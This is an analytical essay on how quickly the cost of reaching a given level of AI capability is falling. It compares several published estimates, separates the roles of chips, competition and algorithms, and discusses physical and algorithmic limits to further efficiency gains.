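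Suppose that in January the only model to score 75% costs 10 cents a question. In May a new model scores 80% for 4 cents, in August another scores 95% for 20 cents, and in December a fourth scores 76% for 2 cents. The price of scoring at least 75% has fallen from 10 cents to 4 and then to 2, or fivefold in a year. The August model doesn't affect this price, although it is the most capable. The price of each model stayed the same, so an index that followed individual models would show no fall.

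*Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El, Suzgun and colleagues, 2025) divides the cost of an attempt by its probability of success, which avoids having to choose a score. At 4 cents an attempt and 80% accuracy, a correct answer costs 5 cents. This assumes that the user can recognise a wrong answer and try again.

### The cheapest way to reach a score

The best-known recent estimate comes from Epoch AI. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, September 2026) tracked the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games of skill. That cost fell by about 47% a quarter, or about 13-fold a year (0.53⁴ ≈ 7.9% of the starting cost).

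The average covers very different rates. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), a summary of the report, puts the annual fall in cost at a factor of 7 to 10 for games and 16 to 19 for mathematics. The rate depends even more on how recently a model first reached a given score. The cost of that score falls by a factor of 75 a year at first, but by only 4.7 a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that a company can charge a premium for a new level of performance until competitors catch up.

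The main example uses GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of PhD-level science. In January 2025, a model in OpenAI's o3 line could score 75% for about $0.30 a question. Just under 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for $0.0004 a question. The price fell 725-fold, or about 80-fold a year, so the example illustrates the early rate of 75-fold a year much better than the average of 13-fold.

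Prices also tend to fall in steps. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, costs changed little between 2025 and 2026 and then dropped sharply in the middle of 2026, according to TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast* (2026). A yearly rate calculated from such data depends a lot on the start and end dates.

In November 2026, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis reported in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* that GPT-6.2 Sol had matched GPT-6 Astra's overall score at about 15% of the cost per task. Astra had come out less than three months earlier, tying Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at about 40% of Fable's cost per task (Artificial Analysis, *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1*, 2026). If both comparisons used the same version of the Intelligence Index, matching Fable 5.1's score now costs about 6% of what it cost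 with Fable.

A 6.7-fold fall in under three months is a poor basis for an annual trend. At that rate, the price would fall by a factor of several thousand in a year. Part of the fall may also be the end of a launch premium, since Astra's price per token was 2.5 times that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Hardware, competition and algorithms

Prices can fall because chips become cheaper, because sellers accept lower margins, or because models and their software need less computation. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, tried to separate these causes. They took token prices from archived web pages for April 2024 to November 2025, using the cheapest provider of each model. They multiplied these by the number of tokens each model had used on a benchmark, and then fitted a regression:

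log(price) = a + b × logit(score) + c × time

The logit is ln(score / (1 − score)), which stretches the scale near 100%, where each further point is harder to gain. The coefficient c is the yearly change in price at a constant score. The main sample excludes any model that an earlier model had beaten on both score and price.

The price of a given level of capability fell 5.3-fold a year on GPQA Diamond and 11.7-fold a year on competition mathematics problems in the style of the AIME, an American school contest. For SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, the estimate was 4.7-fold a year, but the 90% interval runs from 0.7 to 32, so the price may have risen.

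To remove the effect of margins, Gundlach and colleagues looked at open-weight models, where competition should keep prices close to cost. The GPQA price of these models fell 4.6-fold a year. Dividing 5.3 by 4.6 leaves a factor of 1.15 for competition. They then assumed that the cost of a given amount of chip performance falls 30% a year, a factor of 1 / 0.7 = 1.43. Dividing 4.6 by 1.43 leaves 3.2, which they attribute to better algorithms. The same steps give a similar remainder for the mathematics test:

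| Yearly fall in price | GPQA Diamond | AIME-style problems |
|---|---|---|
| Competition | 1.15× | 2.5× |
| Hardware | 1.43× | 1.43× |
| Algorithms | 3.2× | 3.3× |
| All three multiplied | 5.3× | 11.7× |

The estimates of 3.2 for GPQA and 3.3 for the mathematics problems are less precise than their agreement suggests, with 90% intervals of 1.5 to 6.8 and 1.4 to 7.9. Competition's share of the fall in price for GPQA is calculated from the difference between 5.3 and 4.6, which could easily be due to chance.

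The hardware figure is probably a small problem. Gundlach and colleagues used a factor of 1.43 a year, but they took it from a page titled "Performance per dollar improves around 30% each year", and a 30% improvement is a factor of 1.3. A newer estimate from Epoch AI is that chip performance per dollar grew 49% a year from 2023 to 2025. The algorithmic factor for GPQA would be 3.5 with the 30% figure and 3.1 with the 49% figure. But both figures measure arithmetic per dollar, and Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, note that new chips can improve inference by much more than their arithmetic rate suggests. If inference per dollar of hardware doubled each year, the algorithmic factor would be 2.3.

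Saad-Falcon and colleagues found that energy efficiency at constant hardware rose 3.1-fold from 2023 to 2025. Gundlach and colleagues compare this gain with their own figure of 3× a year, but it amounts to only about 1.8-fold a year, which suggests that 3× may be too high.

"Algorithms" here means everything the other two factors leave out. It includes model improvements, such as better training data, mixture-of-experts designs and distillation (training a small model on the outputs of a larger one), and software improvements, such as faster kernels and better scheduling. If a well-run service gains a factor of 1.2 to 2 from its software in a year, better models must account for the remaining factor of 1.6 to 2.7. Closing the gap between current software and the limits of the chip would therefore explain at most around half of the algorithmic fall on a logarithmic scale, and much less of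 the 13×.

### Prices across the whole market

Most customers don't use the cheapest model that passes a particular test. To measure how prices changed in general, *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) collected 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models and combined scores from 64 benchmarks into a single scale of capability. The main results cover January 2025 to July 2026.

Zhu states yearly price changes in natural logarithms. A fall of one log point means dividing the price by e, about 2.7, and a fall of 0.1 is roughly 10%. Changes in log points can be added together instead of multiplied as factors.

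A matched-model index, which tracks the price of each model already on sale, fell by only 0.07 log points a year, or 7%. AI companies usually release a better model at a similar price rather than cut the price of an existing one, and this kind of index doesn't count the improvement as a fall in price. According to Zhu, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics uses matched models for software in its consumer price index, so official figures would also miss most of the fall in the price of a given capability.

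A hedonic index accounts for the better models by adjusting for quality:

log(price) = a + b × capability + month effect

Here b measures how much price rises with capability, and the month effects track the price of constant capability. That price fell by 0.51 log points a year (95% interval 0.11 to 0.89), or 40%.

The whole fall comes from better models. The average posted price rose by 0.07 log points a year, but the average capability of the models on sale rose by 1.46 standard deviations over the 18 months, and one standard deviation typically added 0.56 to the log of the price. Zhu values the gain in capability at 0.58 log points a year. Subtracting the 0.07 rise in posted prices leaves a fall of 0.51 log points a year.

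In the first version, Zhu estimated a faster fall of 0.73. That estimate included August 2026, when the prices came from a different source, and most of the models listed in both July and August had not changed price. In the revision, Zhu also withdrew a result on the price per completed task. Artificial Analysis measured each model's tokens per task only once, in the summer of 2026, so Zhu had to apply that count to earlier months. The resulting estimates are too imprecise to show whether this price rose or fell. One is a rise of 0.31 log points a year, with an interval from a fall of 0.61 to a rise of 1.45.

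### Why the estimates differ

The three studies look much further apart as factors than as log points, but the difference is large either way:

| What falls in price | Factor per year | Log points per year | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| A score that a model has just reached | 75× | 4.32 | Roodman and Bye |
| A given score, average of five tests | 13× | 2.56 | Roodman and Bye |
| A given score, AIME-style problems | 11.7× | 2.46 | Gundlach and colleagues |
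| A given score, GPQA Diamond | 5.3× | 1.67 | Gundlach and colleagues |
| A score that a model reached two years ago | 4.7× | 1.55 | Roodman and Bye |
| A token from an average model, adjusted for capability | 1.7× | 0.51 | Zhu |
| A token from an unchanged model | 1.07× | 0.07 | Zhu |

Part of the difference arises because Roodman and Bye follow the cheapest model while Zhu averages over the market. When Gundlach and colleagues included models that weren't the best value, the yearly fall in price on GPQA slowed from a factor of 5.3 to 3.8. But Zhu also tracked the lowest price per token among models above the 75th percentile of January 2025 capability. It fell by 0.84 log points a year, a factor of 2.3, which is still far below 13.

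The number of tokens used per question probably explains more. Zhu's main index measures the price of a token, while Roodman searched over models, reasoning settings and token budgets for the cheapest way to reach a score. A newer model may reach 75% on GPQA with almost no reasoning, while an older one had to write thousands of tokens first. At an illustrative $1 per million tokens, Luna's $0.0004 would buy only 400 tokens, including the question, and at $0.20 per million it would buy 2,000.

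Counting the tokens used can also make the price of a given capability appear to fall more slowly, because longer reasoning offsets part of the fall in the price per token. Gundlach and colleagues give this as one reason why their rates are lower than Epoch AI's 2025 estimates, which used prices per token and ranged from a 9-fold to a 900-fold fall per year. Models that reason at length can still be very cheap when someone looks for the shortest answer that passes.

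In all three studies, how fast prices fall depends on the capability level being measured. Gundlach and colleagues found that prices fell 31-fold a year for the highest band of GPQA scores and 1.7-fold for the lowest. In Zhu's data, the price of the cheapest model above the median fell by 0.46 log points a year, about half the rate for the cheapest model above the 75th percentile. A study of capability levels that models have only just reached will therefore show much faster price falls than a study of the whole market, even if both are accurate.

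The measured rate of decline also depends on the test, but studies disagree about which tests show the fastest fall. Gundlach and colleagues found the fastest fall on AIME-style problems. They report that Erol and colleagues found prices falling only 3.2-fold a year on the 2024 AIME, compared with 24.5-fold on MATH 500, an easier set. Both groups had data on few models over short periods, so a single cheap release could change either group's estimates substantially.

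The periods also differ. Roodman's data begin in 2023, those of Gundlach and colleagues in April 2024, and Zhu's main window in January 2025. Half of the total fall in Zhu's index came in two months, February and September 2025. Nearly all of the September fall came from new releases, mainly GPT-5 nano and GPT-5 mini. The index didn't fall from January to July 2026.

Cheap models improved a lot in roughly those months. CatalystNeuro's *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x* finds, from Artificial Analysis data, that the cost per task at one level of capability fell from $1.22 in February 2026 to $0.022 in August, a factor of 56. This is an extreme case, since the same post puts the fall for a given level at about 30-fold over the previous year. The market average can still be flat if one or two very cheap models appear among hundreds that stay the same.

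A simple average of price declines may understate what customers gain, because they can switch to better offers. For 56 models with usage data in 2025, Zhu found that quality-adjusted prices fell by a factor of 7 a year (1.94 log points) when every model counted equally, and by a factor of 22 (3.07 log points) when models were weighted by the tokens people bought. The data come from a single marketplace where customers can switch models unusually easily, so 22 is probably too high for buyers in general.

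### Subsidies and margins

Investors have financed large losses at AI companies. Nils Lehr, a reader commenting on Roodman and Bye's summary, asks how much of the fall in prices those investors paid for, and expects the decline to be much slower once losses are included.

A subsidy would have to grow every year to make prices fall faster, because a constant one would only make them lower. There is also little sign that AI companies sell tokens far below the cost of producing them. Anthropic's revenue, for example, is well above its total spending on compute. Some products may still lose money, particularly free ones and subscriptions with heavy users.

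Falling margins are a more serious possibility. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Observations About LLM Inference Pricing* (2025) found that prices for the same model often differ tenfold between providers, and estimated that many proprietary models sell at a substantial mark-up. A company with a large mark-up can cut its price sharply when a rival appears.

Shrinking margins can make prices fall faster than costs only for a limited time. At 13-fold a year, prices fall by a factor of 169 in two years, compared with 21 at the 4.6-fold rate for open-weight models. For margins to explain the difference, a model's price would have to start at eight times the cost of serving it and fall to that cost. That is conceivable for a new model without competitors, but once the margin is gone, any further fall in price has to come from lower costs. Margins could therefore explain much of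 the very fast fall just after a capability level is reached, but much less of the fall over many years.

A single price cut can badly distort a comparison between two dates. OpenAI's 80% cut for Luna, which may partly reflect a smaller margin, equals 1.6 log points, or about seven and a half months of Roodman's average trend. If Luna was the cheapest model at CatalystNeuro's level in August, the cut accounts for a factor of 5 in the 56-fold price drop, and everything else accounts for a factor of 11.

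### Models tuned to the tests

A company can train a small model to do well on popular benchmarks, and test questions can leak into training data by accident. In either case the model may reach the required score without being able to replace the older model in ordinary work.

Luna also does well on tests other than GPQA. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-5.6 benchmarks across Intelligence, Speed and Cost* (2026) reports that Luna scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis index at its highest setting, against 59 for Sol, and cost about 80% less per task. CatalystNeuro gives Luna 47 at a lower setting and 37.4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from September 2025 that many programmers used for real work. The index averages nine evaluations, and multi-step agentic tasks make up a third of it. These scores are good evidence that cheap models have become more capable in general, though a company could in principle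 tune a model to all nine evaluations.

Zhu tested models across the market for contamination, which occurs when a model has trained on a benchmark's questions. Ten benchmarks, called anchors, link older and newer models on the capability scale. Zhu could test nine of them, and six behaved differently for models released in different years. Contamination would produce this pattern, but other differences between the years could too.

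Removing the six left the ranking of the models almost unchanged, with a correlation of 0.998, but slowed the fall in prices. The size of the effect depends on how Zhu handles errors in the capability estimates:

| Treatment of errors in capability | All ten anchors | Without the six |
|---|---|---|
| Random draws from the plausible range (main method) | 0.51 | 0.34 |
| Shrinking uncertain estimates towards the average | 0.75 | 0.35 |
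| Taking each estimate as exact | 0.89 | 0.38 |

The index changes even though the ranking doesn't, because the index depends on how far apart the models are in capability. If a new model costs the same as an old one, the quality-adjusted price falls more when the new model is much better than when it is only slightly better, but the ranking is the same either way. Without the six anchors, a given gain in capability was associated with a much smaller difference in price, so the improvement in the models on sale was worth less.

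Contamination could thus account for between a third and somewhat more than half of the fall that Zhu measures. The intervals for two of the three estimates without the six anchors also include the possibility that the price did not fall. Roodman's 13× is probably at least as exposed to contamination, because it comes from five benchmarks taken separately, and a model needs to be good at only one of them to lower the price on that benchmark.

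### Which rate to use

The right figure depends on the question. The ranges below are judgements based on the three studies.

| Question | Measure | Yearly fall |
|---|---|---|
| How soon will a score that only the best models reach become cheap? | Cheapest model, recent level | 30× to 75×, slowing within two years |
| How fast does a score that many models reach get cheaper? | Cheapest model, older level | 2× to 5× |
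| How much less computation does a given score need? | Open-weight prices, adjusted for hardware | 2× to 3.5× |
| How fast do posted prices fall for a given quality? | Hedonic index | 1.4× to 2.4× |
| What does a customer save by keeping the same model? | Matched-model index | 1.07× |

The third row is the relevant one for the premise that closing the efficiency gap makes capability cheaper. Falling margins and cheaper chips would lower prices even without better software or models. A forecast that multiplies 13× by a separate factor for better kernels or cheaper chips would count some gains twice.

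None of these rates measures how fast the cost of finished work falls. Another commenter on Roodman and Bye's summary, Mira, points out that open-ended work also involves retries, checking and a person who approves the result. If a person spends a dollar's worth of time checking each answer, a 725-fold fall in the price of the answer, from 30 cents to $0.0004, cuts the total cost by 23%, from $1.30 to $1.00.

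## How much room is left in models, algorithms and chips

Better models account for about half or more of the yearly fall in the computation needed to reach a given benchmark score, so costs could keep falling even if engineers perfected every kernel. It is much harder to estimate how far they could fall, because a chip's specifications give a limit for a kernel but not for a model.

### How a small model catches up with a large one

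The simplest way to make a small model as good as a larger one is to train it for longer. Scaling laws, which researchers fit to the results of many training runs, relate a model's size and training to its loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text:

avoidable loss = a / N^α + b / D^β

Here N is the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. Suppose both exponents are 0.35, which is close to published fits, and each term contributes 0.1 to a total of 0.2. Halving the number of weights raises the weights term to 0.127. To bring the total back to 0.2, the developer has to train on 2.5 times as many tokens. Training then takes 1.25 times as much computation, but each token the model later generates takes half as much. A quarter-size model needs 16 times the tokens and 4 times the training computation. Below about a seventh of the original size, the weights term alone exceeds 0.2,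 so no amount of training can bring the total back to 0.2.

AI companies have already gained much of what they can from training smaller models on more text. Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han write in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026) that frontier models are trained on up to 100 times as much text as would make training cheapest. Training on 100 times as much text would shrink the model in the example to a bit less than a quarter of its original size. Even unlimited further training would shrink it by less than another factor of two.

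Better training text can move this floor. Patel and Han combined each year's public training recipe from 2019 to 2025 with each year's public text collection and trained small models on the combinations. They then compared the computation needed to reach the same score on ten fairly easy tests. Better data reduced the computation needed by a factor of 12, and better recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7. Multiplied together, these gains would be 44-fold, but the joint gain they measured was 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years. They warn that careful text selection may help large models less, and that most of these collections are selections from the same stock of web pages.

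*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) lists distilling a larger model into a smaller one, along with longer training, as a way to get more out of each weight. But distilled models don't always use their weights better. If a model has half as many weights as its teacher but performs like one with 40% as many, it is cheaper to run, although each weight contributes less.

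Sparse attention reduces how much of the cache a model reads, but not how many of the weights. The median prompt in SemiAnalysis' agent traces is 140,000 tokens long. A model that picked out the 2,000 most relevant tokens would read about a seventieth as much of the cache, not counting the work of picking them. This could save a lot in long conversations but almost nothing in short ones.

### The densing law

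In *Densing Law of LLMs* (2024), Xiao, Cai and colleagues tried to measure the combined effect of such improvements. They trained a family of small reference models and used them to estimate how large a reference model would have to be to match a given model's score. The given model's "capability density" is that estimated size divided by its actual size. For example, a model with 2 billion weights that performs like a reference model with 6 billion has a density of 3. Across 29 open models and five benchmarks, the highest density doubled about every 3.3 months, which is about a twelvefold increase per year.

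The growth in density overstates how fast the total cost falls, because part of it comes from longer training. The calculation assumes that the reference models train on one trillion tokens, so a model trained on ten trillion gets a higher density even if nothing else about it is better. *Small models, big threats* (2026) finds that the model size needed for a given score is shrinking, and mentions that developers may also have tuned small models to popular benchmarks. Distillation and pruning (removing weights) usually lowered density in the cases that Xiao and colleagues compared.

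The model size required for a fixed level of capability can't have kept halving every 3.3 months. In one of their examples, Mistral-7B came out in September 2023, and a model with 2.4 billion weights matched it about four months later. If the required size had kept halving at that rate of once every 3.3 months, a model with some 2 million weights would match Mistral-7B today. Storing only 64 numbers for each token in a vocabulary of 32,000 would use up all of those weights. *Condensing Law of Security Information* (2026) still quotes the 3.3-month figure without this qualification.

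*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) accepts that the densing law holds for reasoning, and gives the example of a 7-billion-weight model from 2026 that matches a 70-billion-weight model from 2023. But a factor of ten in three years is a doubling every 11 months, or 2.2-fold a year, which is far below the densing law's rate and close to the lower end of the price-based estimates.

Li finds almost no improvement over time in factual recall at a given model size. The test has 1,400 questions, many about obscure matters such as the year a small museum opened or the field of a little-known computer scientist. Among 100 open models, scores rose with the number of weights, but at constant size they rose by only 0.13 percentage points a month (95% interval −0.04 to 0.33), while the densing law would predict 1.29. Li dropped questions that a stronger model got wrong and a weaker one got right,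 which tends to strengthen the link between size and score but seems unlikely to explain a tenfold difference.

This result is to be expected, because a model can't work out an institution's founding year from anything else and so has to store it. If the year could be any of 500, it carries about 9 bits of information. Li cites measurements that models store between 2 and 3.6 bits of fact per weight. At 2 bits, the founding years of a billion institutions would take 4.5 billion weights. A weight stored in four bits can't hold more than four bits of fact, so if models keep the same capacity at that precision, they are within a factor of about two of the limit.

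This limits memory rather than arithmetic. In mixture-of-experts models, the total number of weights predicted Li's scores better than the number active for each token, so a model can apparently store many facts without using them all for each token. It can also look facts up in a database.

### Gains that depend on scale

Past progress in training looks like a reason to expect much more. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that better methods cut the computation needed to train a model of a given quality by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) investigated which inventions produced that gain.

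In one study, researchers removed improvements from a small transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, and measured how much more computation it needed to reach the same loss. Most of the improvements had reduced the computation needed by less than a factor of two. Multiplying the individual gains suggested that the modern transformer should be 21.7 times as efficient as an LSTM, the older design that transformers replaced, but it was only 7.9 times as efficient when measured directly. Even with published estimates for improvements the researchers didn't test, the total efficiency gain for small models was less than 100-fold.

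Gundlach and colleagues found most of the remaining gain by comparing designs at different scales. The transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM at one level of loss and 29 times as efficient at a lower one. Extrapolating to 2023 training budgets, they estimate that the switch to transformers multiplied efficiency by 352. A better balance between model size and training text multiplied it by another 3.7, and everything else by 2.6, for a total gain of about 3,360 times. The first two changes, whose gains depend on scale, make up 88% of the total in logarithmic terms.

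The extrapolation is very long, since the models had at most 29 million weights and the 2023 budget is roughly a million times the computation at which the fitted curves begin. Ho and colleagues looked for such changes in historical data and found little sign of them. But later models in such data are usually larger too, so it is hard to separate the effect of better methods from that of scale. The experiments are probably better evidence on this point, though the factor of 352 could easily be far off.

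If the result is roughly right, a small model benefits less from better training methods than the headline figures suggest. Much of its improvement comes from longer training, better text and the outputs of a larger model, so low inference costs depend partly on heavy spending on training.

The size of past gains is also weak evidence of how much room remains. Gundlach and colleagues describe a sequence of ever larger mixture-of-experts models that improves by 63% a year relative to an LSTM but has a constant twofold advantage over an ordinary transformer. Another 22,000-fold gain would probably require an invention comparable to the transformer, and small experiments might not reveal its value.

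Estimates of the yearly rate have similar problems. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates with halving times of six to eight months. One is for training computation and another comes from the price of answers, so their agreement may be a coincidence. According to Epoch AI's *the least understood driver of ai progress*, relaxing some of the usual assumptions could change certain estimates by nearly a factor of ten.

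### Fewer operations, on chips and on paper

Even with the model fixed, a better algorithm can sometimes reach the same result in fewer operations. Consider multiplying three tables of numbers, sized 1,000 by 10, 10 by 1,000 and 1,000 by 10. Multiplying the first two tables first creates a table with a million entries and takes 20 million multiplications in total. Multiplying the last two first creates a table with 100 entries and takes 200,000 in total. The 2.04-fold saving that Huang and colleagues found in DeepSeek's attention comes from this kind of reordering. Operators can use it immediately on existing chips, but it applies to one step, and those whose software already uses the better order gain nothing.

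Many famous results of 2026 have no such use yet. The fast Fourier transform, which splits a signal into frequencies, takes on the order of N log N operations for N samples. Since the 1960s, nobody had found a method whose operation count grew more slowly. In October, OpenAI proved that log N could be replaced by log N to the power 1 − 10⁻¹³. *Faster Fourier Transform* (Cook, 2026) calls this amazing but "of absolutely no practical value, for now". The improvement saves about three operations in every ten trillion for a million samples, ignoring constant factors.

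In November, OpenAI proved a much stronger result, that about N × √(log N) operations are enough and no method can do substantially better. With a million samples, the square root reduces the logarithmic factor from roughly 20 to 4.5. Maier (2026), in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims*, therefore puts the largest possible saving at a factor of four to five, ignoring constants that the paper doesn't give and that may be huge. The proof also counts only arithmetic, not data movement.

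Turning this into a practical program wouldn't make a language model run faster, because the model spends most of its time on matrix multiplication and attention rather than Fourier transforms. Halving the arithmetic also saves no time when memory limits decoding. The result does show that a method can seem optimal for sixty years and then turn out not to be.

OpenAI's result on matrix multiplication, from the same day, is more relevant. The usual method takes n³ multiplications for two n by n matrices. OpenAI proved that the lowest possible exponent is exactly 9/4. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) also reports that matrices of any size n require at least n^(9/4) / 2 multiplications or divisions. For the 4,096 by 4,096 matrices in KernelArc's test, this bound is 67 million, while the usual method takes 69 billion, so the proof does not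 rule out a method with 1,024 times fewer multiplications.

No known method comes close to this at practical sizes. *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (2026) gives an explicit algorithm that approaches the exponent of 9/4, but describes it as "galactic" because its hidden constants are enormous. The speedup would also be much smaller than a factor of 1,024. At 16 bits per number, an H100 has to move about 101 megabytes to read the two matrices and write the result, which takes 30 microseconds. The usual arithmetic takes at least 139 microseconds, so this multiplication would be at most 4.6 times as fast even if the arithmetic took no time.

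Still, AI systems are now producing results that specialists thought were decades away. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, writes that he never expected proving any exponent above 2 to be much easier than settling P versus NP, the most famous open question in computer science. None of these algorithms is practical, but some later ones may be.

### No known minimum for a capability

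Mathematicians can prove a lower bound on the computation needed for matrix multiplication because the product of two matrices has an exact definition, but "answering science questions at PhD level" has no such definition. The minimum computation for a published test is close to zero because a program could look up the answers. GPQA Diamond, for example, has 198 questions with four options each, so all its answers fit in 396 bits. A useful bound would have to cover questions that nobody has written yet, and no one has stated that requirement precisely enough to prove anything about it.

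People therefore rely on judgement, and they disagree. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) considers small models "surely quite far from being optimally designed and trained", partly because of how much they can already do. This is plausible, but it doesn't measure how far from optimal they are. Brian, writing on the Effective Altruism Forum when GPT-4 was new, argued that the easy gains from kernel optimisation were gone and that AI progress was slowing or about to slow. Three years later, OpenAI still cut its serving costs by 20% with better kernels and related work, and AI progress had not slowed.

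### Energy per operation

Chips do have physical limits. A B200 can draw about 1,000 watts and do 4,500 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which comes to 0.22 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation. With 4-bit numbers, it can work twice as fast, at about 0.11 picojoules per operation. These figures assume the chip is fully busy. In the earlier example of a lone user and a 70-billion-weight model, the same power would come to 62 picojoules per operation, although a mostly idle chip draws less power.

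*Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (2023) estimates how energy-efficient processors built from conventional transistors could become. It adds up the energy needed to switch the transistors, charge the wires between them and make up for leakage. The central estimate is about 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule, or 0.0002 picojoules per operation, which is around 500 times better than the B200's peak. The estimate is meant to be accurate only to an order of magnitude, so the true factor could be 50 or 5,000.

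Thermodynamics sets a more basic limit. Rolf Landauer showed in 1961 that erasing one bit of information releases at least

E = k × T × ln 2

of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T the absolute temperature. At 300 kelvin, roughly room temperature, that is 1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693 = 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A 4-bit operation on a B200 uses about 39 million times as much.

The available room is smaller than the factor of 39 million, because each operation erases many bits. If each operation erases 100, the factor is 390,000. Transistors also need far more energy than Landauer's limit to switch reliably. In principle, a reversible computer, which never erases information, could use less than the limit, but nobody has built a useful one.

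Using less electricity wouldn't by itself make answers much cheaper. At $0.08 per kilowatt-hour, a B200's power costs 8 cents an hour, while renting the chip costs a few dollars an hour. Energy efficiency matters mainly because it lets a chip do more work within its power and cooling limits. If a future chip cost the same and drew the same power but did 500 times as many operations, each operation would cost 1/500 as much.

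### The comparison with the brain

The human brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody knows how many operations a second to credit it with. Any comparison of its energy efficiency with AI's depends on that number, although people often take the 20 watts as proof that AI wastes enormous amounts of energy. In a 2020 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith estimated that between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ operations a second would probably be enough to match the brain's performance.

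| Operations per second credited to the brain | Energy per operation | Compared with a B200 at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 2 picojoules | 18 times as much |
| 10¹⁵ | 0.02 picojoules | about a sixth |
| 10¹⁷ | 0.0002 picojoules | about 1/560 |

The brain could therefore be less efficient than a current chip or close to the estimated efficiency limit for conventional transistors. All three rows also assume that an operation in a chip is as useful as one in a brain, which might not be true.

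On some whole tasks, though, AI may use less energy than the brain. If a person takes an hour to write 1,000 words, their brain uses 72,000 joules. The ideal B200 service in the earlier example generated 32,000 tokens a second, so 1,000 words would take about 42 joules. A real service might use ten times as much energy per token, and a reasoning model might generate ten times as many tokens, but the total would still be only about 4,200 joules. The person's text may be better, and some tasks that people do easily are still hard for AI.

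The brain shows that human intelligence can run on 20 watts, but not that transistors could do the same or that anyone knows how to write the software. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* argues that current AI models are a better guide than biology to the size of future ones, which probably won't copy the brain.

### Claims of enormous waste

Gwern, in *LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think*, starts from a task that a 70-billion-weight Llama model finished in 1.5 seconds on a Cerebras chip, at 1,500 tokens a second. The essay lists ten ways to go faster, including smaller models, shorter reasoning, larger vocabularies, higher clock speeds and chips with the weights built in. If someone combined them all, Gwern "wouldn't be surprised" by a time of about 10 milliseconds, which is 150 times faster.

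A rough bound suggests this may be possible, though not with the same model. At that speed, the task took about 2,250 tokens. Cerebras lists an on-chip memory bandwidth of 21 petabytes a second, enough to read 140 gigabytes of weights in 6.7 microseconds. Reading them once per token would take 15 milliseconds for the whole answer. A model a quarter of the size that wrote half as many tokens would lower the bound to about 2 milliseconds. A real system would be slower, because 6.7 microseconds leaves only about 80 nanoseconds for each of the model's 80 layers, and signals also need time to cross the chip.

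Even if the guess is right, it is about speed, not cost. Gwern suggests, for example, running ten copies at once and keeping the best answer, which would make each answer more expensive. Overclocking with heavy cooling probably would too.

Trask's estimate of waste is far larger, a factor of between 140,000 and 5.5 billion. It includes a factor of 3.5 for ending retraining, which would reduce a company's total spending but not the cost of inference. Without that factor, the range is 40,000 to 1.6 billion.

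The figures for sparsity are also inconsistent. Trask assumes 1,933 to 2.6 million books per library section and 100 to 300 pages per book. Multiplying these gives 193,000 to 780 million, but the estimate uses 4,000 to 39 million. The figures would match if Trask divided the low end by 50 and the high end by 20 to remove savings DeepSeek had already made, but the number of books per section already accounts for those savings.

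The high end is impossible for anything like a current model. DeepSeek V3 uses about 37 billion weights for each token, and dividing that by 39 million leaves about 950 weights, fewer than the several thousand numbers the model uses to represent a single token. The low end conflicts with another of Trask's ideas, a "cognitive core" of logic and grammar that every answer needs. If this core made up 1% of the weights that a token now uses, skipping the rest would reduce the number of weights used by at most a factor of 100.

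Trask does give a good explanation for why waste persists. A lab in a race may prefer to spend $100 million and finish training in three months rather than spend $10 million and finish in eight. This makes it plausible that large savings remain, but it doesn't show how large they are.

### Which limits are derived

| Limit or claim | Room beyond current systems | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Time for a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix multiplication on an H100 | At most 4.6× | Derived from the chip's memory bandwidth |
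| Facts stored per 4-bit weight | About 1.1× to 2× | Derived limit, measured capacity |
| Energy to erase a bit | 390,000×, if an operation erases 100 bits | Derived limit, assumed number of bits |
| Energy per operation with conventional transistors | About 500× | Estimate, to an order of magnitude |
| Speed of one programming task | 150× | Gwern's guess |
| Total spending on computation | 140,000× to 5.5 billion× | Trask's guess |
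| Computation needed for a capability | Unknown | No known bound |

The derived limits all allow the computation needed for a given score to keep falling by a factor of 2 to 3.5 a year for several more years. Whether it does depends on how soon people or AI systems find better models and how much companies keep spending on training.

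## What efficiency gains mean for forecasts of cost

Headroom is a ratio and a price trend is a rate, so a forecaster has to convert one into the other before comparing them. If a one-off gain makes something h times cheaper, and its cost was already falling by a factor of g each year, the gain is worth this much of the trend:

years = ln(h) / ln(g)

A threefold efficiency gain equals about five months of progress (ln 3 / ln 13 = 0.43 years) on the 13-fold annual trend that Roodman and Bye measured, and one year on a threefold annual trend.

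| One-off gain | On a 13× trend | On a 5× trend | On a 3× trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25× | 1 month | 1.7 months | 2.4 months |
| 2× | 3 months | 5 months | 8 months |
| 3× | 5 months | 8 months | 1 year |
| 10× | 11 months | 17 months | 2.1 years |

The first row shows a gain the size of the one OpenAI reported from its kernel work in July 2026. The last column suits gains in serving software best, because 3× is roughly the rate at which the computation needed to reach a given score falls. The 13× trend also includes cheaper chips and shrinking margins.

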